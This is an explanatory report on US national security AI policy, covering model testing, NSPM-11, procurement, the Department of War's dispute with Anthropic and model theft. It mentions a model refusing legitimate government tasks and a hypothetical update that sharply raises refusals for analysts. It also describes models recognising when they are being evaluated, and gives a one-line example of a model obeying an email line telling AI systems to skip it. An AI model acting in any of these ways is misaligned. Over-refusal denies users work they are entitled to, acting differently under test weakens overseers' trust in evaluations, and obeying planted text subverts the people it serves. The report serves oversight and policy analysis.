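| Quality | Definition in brief | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required | The model catches the required share of relevant reports every night | Its catch rate on ordinary reports drops from 90 percent one night to 60 percent the next |
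| Robustness | Keeps performing when conditions change | It still works tolerably when smugglers change their code words | It marks every report in an unfamiliar dialect as irrelevant |
| Steerability | Can be shaped toward given objectives | An analyst tells it to look for drone engines too, and it does | It obeys a line in an intercepted email that tells AI systems to skip the message |
| Controllability | Can be monitored and corrected | Staff notice that it has started missing reports and restore the previous version | It keeps no record of the reports it passed over, so nobody can find its misses |

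The full definitions leave the hardest decisions to someone else. A reliable system must perform "without failure", which taken literally would rule out every language model, since they all make mistakes. A robust system must maintain "a level of performance", but the definition doesn't specify what level. Steerability does not depend on whether the objectives are good. A model that faithfully pursues an unlawful objective is still steerable, so the law and the people in charge have to prevent that.

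The White House separately ordered "rigorous" testing that must assure reliability, confidentiality, integrity, availability and interoperability. Reliability is the only one of the four qualities on that list. The public text also doesn't require agencies to finish testing a system before people start using it. ICD 505 partly fills this gap by requiring risk assessments and periodic tests.

### Testing the flagging model step by step

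Engineers often divide this work into test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. The White House did not define these terms, but they have fairly standard meanings in engineering. The numbers below are invented to show how the process works.

To test the model, the agency collects 10,000 old reports and asks experienced analysts to mark the ones that mattered, without showing them the model's answers. They mark 50. The agency then runs the model, which flags 244 reports.

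The model caught 45 of the 50 relevant reports, a catch rate of 90 percent, and wrongly flagged 199 of the 9,950 others, a false alarm rate of 2 percent. It classified 98 percent of all reports correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would have classified 99.5 percent correctly. The analyst cares more about how many flags are worth reading, and 199 of the 244 flags, or 82 percent, were false.

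Most flags are false because irrelevant reports vastly outnumber relevant ones, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If *b* is the share of reports that matter (the base rate), *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

share of flags that are false = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*]

The next table keeps the model's catch rate and false alarm rate the same and changes only the base rate.

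| Relevant reports in 10,000 | Caught, on average | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 190 | 30 percent |
| 50 | 45 | 199 | 82 percent |
| 5 | 4.5 | 200 | 98 percent |

A vendor can therefore easily mislead a buyer, even by accident. If the vendor demonstrates the model on 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant reports, the model will correctly flag about 450 and wrongly flag about 10. Only 2 percent of the flags in the demonstration will be false, compared with 82 percent on a normal night.

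Verification checks whether the model meets its specification. If the agency asked for a catch rate of at least 90 percent and a false alarm rate of at most 2 percent, the model has narrowly passed. But the test included only 50 relevant reports, so the model's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. A test with 500 relevant reports would narrow that range to about 87 to 92 percent, but analysts would have to read around 100,000 reports to find that many.

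Validation means checking whether the model helps with the mission. If each report takes two minutes to read, the 244 flagged reports take about eight hours, while all 10,000 would take more than 330. A list that is 82 percent false could therefore be very useful. But the model misses five relevant reports, and the agency has to decide whether it can accept that. The agency could also raise the model's threshold for flagging a report. If that cut the false alarm rate to 0.2 percent and the catch rate to 70 percent, only 20 of 55 flags would be false, but the model would miss 15 relevant reports.

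The same error rates would be much more worrying in a model that flagged people. The analyst can dismiss a false flag on a report in two minutes, but 199 people wrongly flagged as suspected smugglers could face surveillance or trouble at the border.

Testing has to continue after the agency starts using the model. Analysts see the false flags but not the misses, so somebody must regularly read a random sample of the reports that the model did not flag. The agency should also repeat the tests when the vendor updates the model or the mix of reports changes. Analysts can change too, and one who has dismissed hundreds of false flags may start dismissing real ones.

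A model that flags items is fairly easy to test because each flag is either right or wrong. A frontier model that searches databases, drafts assessments and takes actions is much harder to test, partly because it may recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a good score is weaker evidence of how it will behave in daily use. Testers therefore have reason to use realistic material and to keep monitoring a model after it passes.

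### The joint strategy and the standard test methods

Two of the documents due in early October 2026 deal with testing and risk. One is the joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance on carrying it out. The DNI, the Secretary of War and the NSA director must coordinate the strategy with the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury. The president's science and national security advisers, the OMB director and the national cyber director review it for the White House.

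The risk management strategy's stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the country's most critical AI systems, which means keeping their information secret, preventing tampering and keeping them running. The flagging model could meet all three standards while 82 percent of its flags were false. The officials may choose to cover accuracy as well, but the order does not clearly require it.

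Accuracy fits better in the second document, a set of standardized TEVV methods. The Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the DNI must submit these to the science adviser and the national cyber director. The methods must cover "conformity verification" and "sustainment" of high-security AI systems, terms the White House did not define. Presumably the first means checking that a system meets a standard, and the second means keeping it up to that standard as models, data and threats change.

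Common testing methods could let agencies rely on each other's results. At present, one agency might report that 2 percent of a model's flags are false and another that 82 percent are, simply because they tested it on different mixes of reports. But the White House only ordered officials to submit the methods, and the public text does not explicitly require agencies to use them. The CNSS policy on AI or contracts could add that requirement. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the memorandum's four pillars will probably become contract requirements.

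Some methods may have to stay secret, since an adversary who knows exactly how an agency checks for tampering can try to evade the check. ODNI could avoid most of that risk by publishing the general approach and keeping the test questions secret.

The White House wanted the roadmap for computing resources to include an AI test range for national security, if Congress provided the money. It also told agencies to prioritize research on making AI more reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It suggested joint exercises, voluntary for companies, in which government and company specialists attack AI systems to find their weaknesses.

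### What the 2024 framework required

President Biden issued NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, together with a much more specific companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
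- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting staff
- infer characteristics such as religion, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
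- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequately warning the reader
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The first three prohibitions mostly repeated existing law. The other six often went further, so withdrawing them matters more.

The Biden White House allowed other risky uses but required extra safeguards for them. It presumed that AI was "high-impact" if it controlled or significantly influenced any of seven kinds of activity. These included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist when that could affect their freedom or job, and using AI alone to produce finished intelligence. The model that flags reports would probably not have counted as high-impact,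 since a person reads each report before acting on it, but a version that labeled people as national security threats to help decide who may enter the country would have counted.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency had to adopt twelve minimum practices. It had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks and test the system in a realistic setting, and it was not supposed to use a system that failed either check. Where feasible, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate the system. Other practices included training operators, guarding against excessive trust in the AI and checking for harmful bias.

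Agencies had 180 days to begin, which put the deadline in late April 2025, three months after Biden left office. The practices were binding for only about 13 months before NSPM-11, under an administration that disliked them. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far agencies followed them.

### What NSPM-11 removed and what remains

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" without naming the framework. That phrase almost certainly includes the framework, because officials wrote the framework to fulfill a section of NSM-25. It is less clear whether the phrase also includes policies that individual agencies wrote to follow the framework.

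The table compares the framework with the public text of NSPM-11. The last column lists the main safeguards that exist independently of both, although ICD 505 refers to NSM-25 in places.

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 | Still in force elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, and agencies could add more | Censorship, embedding ideological bias, unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Constitution, surveillance law, civil rights law |
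| High-impact uses | Seven categories with twelve minimum practices | No such category | ICD 505's minimum safeguards |
| Testing | Required before high-impact use | Required, with no stated timing | ICD 505; a 2025 law on testing standards |
| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses, sent to the White House | None | ICD 505's registry of models |
| Waivers of safeguards | Up to a year, renewable, reported to the White House within three days | None, because there are no minimum practices to waive | ICD 505's waiver rules |
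| Reporting | Yearly oversight reports and public waiver totals | Left to the CNSS policy | Privacy officers' reports under a 2007 law |
| Staff concerns | Channels for reporting unsafe or prohibited uses | None | ICD 505's reporting channel |

NSPM-11 keeps several of the framework's main ideas in different words. Both documents require testing, make people responsible for what AI does, and require agencies to respect free speech and privacy. Both also state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so the framework was only an internal restraint, and someone an agency wrongly flagged could not have sued under it either.

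Before the framework was rescinded, every federal use of AI fell under either the framework or OMB's general AI rules. OMB's current rules do not cover national security systems, so no government-wide rulebook covers AI in these systems until agencies receive the CNSS policy. In the meantime, each agency has to rely on its own policies, ICD 505 and the law.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) is particularly important because the president cannot rescind it by memorandum. It became law in December 2025 and includes the year's intelligence authorization act. The act requires each agency head to track how well the agency's AI performs, including its safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official chosen by the DNI, must set testing standards "in proportion to risk" for common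 tasks such as translation and recognizing objects in images. The DNI's AI policies must also cover, as far as possible, public models that agencies run on classified systems.

These duties are broader than the testing order in NSPM-11, which does not mention fairness. ODNI could satisfy both with one set of standards, but Congress set no deadline for the standards and assigned them to the community's chief AI officer, a post that may be vacant. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that it was unclear whether anyone held the post.

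### The dispute over the safeguards

The administration argues that the old rules slowed agencies down. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The fact sheet also calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable".

The first complaint has some basis. Under the framework, chief AI officers were to promote equity and inclusion in how their agencies governed AI. Agencies also had to check whether high-impact models performed much worse for some demographic groups, although that is a normal part of testing too, since a face-matching model that often confuses members of one ethnic group is a bad model. The complaint about single vendors has little support in the framework, which did not favor any supplier. Twelve practices could clearly delay a useful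 tool, but the White House gave no example of a tool they had delayed.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, took the opposite view. Four days after the president signed the memorandum, EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the White House had paid "lip service" to civil liberties while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. NSM-25's framework had banned certain uses of AI and set out concrete steps for others, but NSPM-11 contained nothing similar.

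EPIC is right that the public text leaves out steps, although the CNSS policy and the classified annex could supply some of them. EPIC went too far in arguing that most of the memorandum conflicts with protecting rights, since much of it concerns hiring, training, computing and security.

EPIC also objected that the White House referred to the privacy of "American citizens". Many legal protections cover "US persons", a group that also includes permanent residents. The memorandum cannot take those protections away, and the president ordered agencies to carry it out consistently with the law. But an official could copy the phrase into new guidance and write AI safeguards that cover only citizens.

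Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, were more favorable in a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Both saw value in the memo's emphasis on accountability but differed on how far to trust it.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum, NSPM-11, as an attempt to combine speed with assurance. The government depends on AI that it did not build and cannot replace, so it needs its own ways to check that AI. Under Biden, companies could volunteer their frontier models for testing by a civilian standards body. NSPM-11 moves testing inside the national security agencies. Nguyen takes the new standard to mean that agencies will test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and cut it off if it goes wrong. That would be a good policy, but the text does not require testing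 before deployment. Nguyen also warned that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and that the memorandum does not settle who decides which uses are lawful. That question was central to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change. He has unusual credibility because he helped write the Biden-era policies that the memorandum criticizes, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. He has doubts about implementation, arguing that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and questioning whether anyone trusts this White House to do so.

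Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break", but he called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

Much of this disagreement arises because Horowitz compared the principles in the two memorandums, which are similar, while EPIC compared the procedures, and most of the old ones are gone. The procedures seem more important for someone a model has wrongly flagged. A commander may be responsible for the error in principle, but somebody has to find it first, and the framework's tests, inventories and independent evaluations existed partly to do that.

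### AI in the 2027 intelligence bills

Nguyen and Horowitz both wanted Congress to get more involved. Nguyen suggested that Congress fund independent evaluation and write into law the memorandum's assurance rules and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. The two intelligence committees have proposed their own AI rules in their bills for fiscal 2027, but neither bill had become law by early August 2026.

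The Senate committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May, about two weeks before the president signed NSPM-11, so the bill is not a response to the memorandum. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes eleven sections on AI. Several of them would add oversight or testing:

- The DNI would report to the intelligence committees on any novel use of AI before agencies deployed it.
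- The DNI would review how agencies use AI to help select targets for lethal attacks, and issue policies to reduce the risks.
- The DNI would issue guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence.
- The community's chief AI officer would review the labeling of AI-generated intelligence and the controls on what information agentic systems can reach.
- The NSA's AI Security Center would give outside researchers a place to test AI security, including that of models not yet released.

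The advance reports would restore some of the scrutiny that the framework required before deployment, but Congress would do it, probably in secret. According to *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, the reports would cover an AI system's risks, the steps to reduce them and plans for future testing.

Kelly's office also announced that the bill would require clear labels on all outputs from an AI system. The committee describes a narrower requirement, with labels only for outputs that help develop or inform lethal targeting. None of the eleven sections would bring back the 2024 list of prohibited uses.

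The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its version of the bill on 20 July, after NSPM-11. Federal News Network reported that the bill would write the position of chief AI officer for the intelligence community into law, as the DNI's main adviser on AI. If the DNI filled the post, the officer would be clearly responsible for the testing standards Congress ordered in 2025. The committee also wanted to "significantly" increase funding for frontier models but gave no figures in the public text.

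Negotiators often drop provisions like these from the final bill. The previous year's House bill included major reforms to how the agencies use public information, and none of them made it into the final law.

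## Buying AI models from commercial companies

US intelligence agencies buy frontier models from the companies that build them, and these companies can attach conditions to a sale. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two of its conditions. The Department of War then excluded the company as a security risk, and the two sides are still in court. That June, the White House ordered agencies in NSPM-11 to buy faster, buy from several companies, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy.

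### How a model reaches a classified network

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave an unusually detailed public account of how Claude reached the Department of War. The process has roughly six steps, some of which can overlap.

1. The government vets the company. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, after 18 months of vetting.
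2. The company signs a contract with the government, or with a contractor that builds the model into its own product. Anthropic did both. Claude Gov, its version for national security users, reached the department through partners' platforms from March 2025. In July the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
3. A cloud provider or contractor hosts a copy of the model. Anthropic hands the model over and cannot see what the department's users type.
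4. Officials approve the system for data of a given sensitivity. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified data. A classified network needs its own authorization to operate.
5. The cloud provider and the department test the model. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behavior with that of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
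6. When the company has a better model, it supplies a complete replacement. A deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so the testing starts again.

Vetting mostly delays newcomers. A startup with the best model could wait a year and a half before it can do classified work, and its model may no longer be the best by then. Every new release also has to be tested again, which delays established vendors as well as newcomers.

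If a company releases a new model every three months and an agency takes nine months to approve each one, the agency's staff will always be about three models behind the public, even if every review starts on release day. If the agency can review only one model at a time, its staff will still be using the first model when it is 18 months old. Cutting the review to three months would leave them one model behind.

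The White House's NSPM-11 requires agencies to change their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". An agency with two approved models can switch if one company falls behind, raises its prices or refuses a contract term. It can also give both models the same task and compare the answers.

Every extra company needs its own vetting, contract and tests. If the reviewers are already the bottleneck, adding companies without adding reviewers makes the queue longer. Agencies, including the CIA, also have their own purchasing offices, so ODNI can't fix the problem by changing a single procedure. A second model won't help during a cloud outage if it runs in the same cloud as the first, and it is a poor backup if nobody has tested the agency's tools with it. The White House did not define "rapid" or say how many vendors are enough.

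### The contract conditions in NSPM-11

Under the assurance pillar, no company or adversary may have even the "capability" to block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which missions depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a demanding condition, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even if it has promised not to. A copy on a government network that the company can't reach comes much closer to meeting the condition. Agencies that read "capability" literally will therefore avoid ordinary online subscriptions for important work.

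The wording is unclear about whether government approval would excuse only a modification or also a shutdown. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies the approval to both. The White House did not define "materially" or say who gives the approval.

It is also unclear whether the condition covers limits on use. A contract that forbids autonomous weapons could arguably "prevent use" of a model, even if the company has no technical way to enforce it. Refusals are another difficult case, because a model trained to decline some requests will decline them wherever it runs.

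The termination order applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policy. It also covers subcontractors, so an agency could not keep using a banned company's model by getting it through a partner. In its introduction to the commentary by Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations described the order as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and said it was widely seen as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The order's wording is broader and would also cover a company that kept altering its models without permission. The White House did not say how many incidents make a pattern, or whether refusing a term during negotiations counts.

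Officials can terminate a contract for default if the company broke it, and the company may then have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. They can also terminate for convenience, which requires no fault, but the government generally pays for work already done. A company that insists on a limit the government agreed to in the contract has not broken it, so termination for convenience would be the more natural route.

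Agency heads can waive the termination order for up to a year if national security requires the relationship, such as for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They do not need White House approval and have 30 days after granting a waiver to report it, so the White House may learn of it only after it takes effect. The public text does not address renewal, so an agency might try to extend a waiver indefinitely.

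### When a safety update changes a fielded model

Suppose an agency uses a company's model to help analysts read intercepted messages about chemical weapons. The company finds that members of the public can trick the same model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. It trains a safer version and switches its public customers to that version overnight.

On the classified network nothing happens, because the old version goes on running there. The company tells the agency about the flaw and offers the new version. The agency then tries both on 1,000 saved prompts, with these invented results:

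| Prompts | Old version refuses | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 about chemical weapons | 2 | 35 |
| 950 about other subjects | 2 | 5 |
| All 1,000 | 4 | 40 |

After the update, refusals rise from 0.4 percent to 4 percent overall, but from 4 percent to 70 percent on chemical weapons, which makes the update of little use to the analysts who need the model most.

The agency could keep the old version for these analysts, since the flaw is less dangerous on a closed network with cleared users, but it would miss the new version's other improvements. It could also ask the company for a version that refuses fewer requests, or switch to another company's model, which is quick only if that model has already been through the six steps.

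So far the company has complied with NSPM-11, because it told the agency and waited. If the agency had been using the model on the company's servers, the overnight change would have reached its analysts without approval, and a jump to 70 percent is surely material. The case is harder if a company announces "improved safety" and gets approval without mentioning the refusals, because the government then knows about the change but not its effect. A good contract would require the company to send test results with each new version and to support the old one for a fixed period if the agency rejects the new one.

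A milder form of this problem occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's needs. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

*Harden It or Ship It?*, a note by the law firm Ward & Berry, argues that NSPM-11 and an executive order on AI security signed three days earlier give companies competing instructions in practice. The hypothetical company would face a similar conflict, because it would have good reason to fix a dangerous flaw at once but would have to let the agency decide when its analysts get the fix.

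### The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

Intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the company's terms for the Defense Department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In fall 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

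Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government.

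Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

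Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

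### The arguments on each side

The department argued that the military must be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not be able to veto operations. Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the administration. He wrote that a company may decline the government's business, but that an essential supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

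Amodei replied that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Michael still saw an operational risk because, he said, Anthropic had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage limits.

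The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic could tamper with Claude. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter future versions before delivering them.

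Anthropic could answer that the department tests every new version before using it, but tests can't find everything. At the May hearing, two of the three appeals judges seemed worried about that. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". This is a real problem, but every company's frontier models have it. The government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its case there depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

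The D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing government tasks. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a contractor. Anthropic replied that, before the designation, Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

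Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the term without speaking publicly. Lin sided with Anthropic, partly because the department had accepted the limits for two years without naming a supply chain risk, and partly because the official memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael's email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur and fits a hard negotiation much better.

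### Two rulings and a pending petition

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the department on 25 September, with Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, although the judges disagreed about much of the same evidence.

| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
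|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense purchasing law that Congress first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who could pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Evidence of a risk | Implausible and apparently a pretext | "Ample support" |
| Motive | Retaliation for speech | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Should have come before the penalties | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
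| Practical result | Blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" helps explain how the courts could reach opposite results. An American company that negotiates openly is clearly a "person" but an unlikely "adversary." Even so, the 2018 law concerns people who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. If "manipulate" includes restrictions that a company discloses to its customers, the law could cover many suppliers.

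The majority was more concerned that models would fail during operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. Henderson had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

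On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the law's history points to different threats.

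The court had not acted on the petition by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

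Contractors have to plan without knowing the outcome. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Stopping entirely would go further than the D.C. Circuit's ruling requires, but may be simpler than proving that no Claude output ends up in a military project.

### Effects on intelligence agencies and the models they use

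The exclusion could cover the Department of War's nine intelligence organizations, half of the community. It is unclear how much access to Claude they have lost. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and started removing Claude, but government lawyers told Lin that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

In April Anthropic announced a project to defend software against attack with a new model, Mythos. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the NSA, one of those nine, had begun deploying it, although the D.C. Circuit had just left the department's exclusion of Anthropic in place. The 180-day removal period could explain why an agency still had an old model but not why it would install a new one. If the reports are right, the NSA apparently considered Mythos too useful to refuse.

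Agencies outside the department were subject to the president's order instead. The departments of State, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security, each of which has an intelligence office, told staff to stop using Anthropic's products before Lin blocked the measures. She did not say whether the intelligence offices had been using Claude. Her account of the agencies that cut ties does not mention the CIA or ODNI, but it covered only agencies in the lawsuit, so the omission shows little about what they did.

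There is little public evidence about suppliers other than Anthropic, and some of it is old. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret cloud for intelligence agencies. In mid-2025 the Department of War signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI announced a new deal with the department on the day of the break with Anthropic. The department's intelligence agencies could get models through these agreements, but the agreements do not show which models analysts use in late 2026. The evidence is clearest for Claude, because Lin listed its use by intelligence agencies among the undisputed facts, though she did not name the agencies that had used it since 2024.

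### Protecting AI companies from theft

The government also wants to stop others from copying the models it buys. A thief can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and run an exact copy. An attacker can also copy a model without a break-in through distillation, which involves sending it a huge number of questions and training another model to imitate its answers. With 10,000 accounts each asking 200 questions a day, an attacker would collect two million examples daily. A distilled copy is usually worse than the original but costs much less than developing a model from scratch.

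Distillation is hard to stop because each question sent to a model can look ordinary, and companies legitimately use the same technique to make smaller versions of their own models. A company can look for suspicious patterns across accounts but may not know who is behind them. An intelligence agency might know, so it is worthwhile for the two to share information.

In NSPM-11, the White House ordered security partnerships with "willing" companies, run through the NSA's AI Security Center. Besides sharing intelligence about threats, agencies may help vet employees, protect data centers and do security research that companies cannot do alone. Vetting and data center security would mainly protect model weights, while intelligence sharing is probably more useful against distillation.

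The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* presented this as protection against Chinese distillation. China is the obvious concern, but the public memorandum does not name it, and the order would cover theft by anyone.

Because the partnerships are voluntary, they depend on companies trusting the agencies with details of their security and staff. A company may hesitate to reveal its weaknesses to a government that could later use them to justify excluding it. But Anthropic kept working with agencies on Mythos while suing the department, and Amodei held talks at the White House in April that the company called "productive and constructive."

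## Approving software once for many agencies

After an agency buys a model or other software, one of its officials has to grant an authorization to operate before staff can use it on the agency's systems. Since 2008 ODNI has wanted agencies to accept each other's security assessments. The shared repository and the reciprocity policies in the March 2026 release are its latest attempt to get them to do so. The Pentagon already had a similar repository, and auditors found that some offices kept their records out of it. ODNI has not published figures on how well its own repository is working.

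### The seven steps to an authorization

ICD 503 governs authorizations in the intelligence community and requires agencies to use a common risk management framework. The current version, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, took effect on 25 October 2024 and replaced one from July 2015. The rules for national security systems build on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework, last revised in December 2018 as Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2. CNSS Instruction 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), covers how to rate a system and choose its protections.

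Suppose the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite images, wants to run a commercial mapping program on its Top Secret network. NIST's framework has seven steps.

1. The agency prepares by deciding who is responsible for the program and which existing protections it can rely on, such as the guards at the data center.
2. It categorizes the program by rating the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. That gives 27 possible combinations. A map of secret sites might rate high for confidentiality but low for availability, if analysts could manage without it for a day.
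3. It selects security controls, which are protections such as encryption and activity logs. The agency starts from a baseline list for the program's ratings and adjusts it.
4. Engineers implement the controls and write down how each one works.
5. An assessor checks whether the controls work as intended. Under ICD 503, the assessor cannot also be the official who approves the program.
6. The authorizing official, normally the agency's chief information officer, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official can approve the program, approve it with conditions or refuse.
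7. The agency monitors the program for changes that could make the decision out of date.

An authorized program can still have known weaknesses. The authorization applies to one network and one environment, so NGA would need another authorization to run the same program on its Secret network.

### Why agencies repeat each other's work

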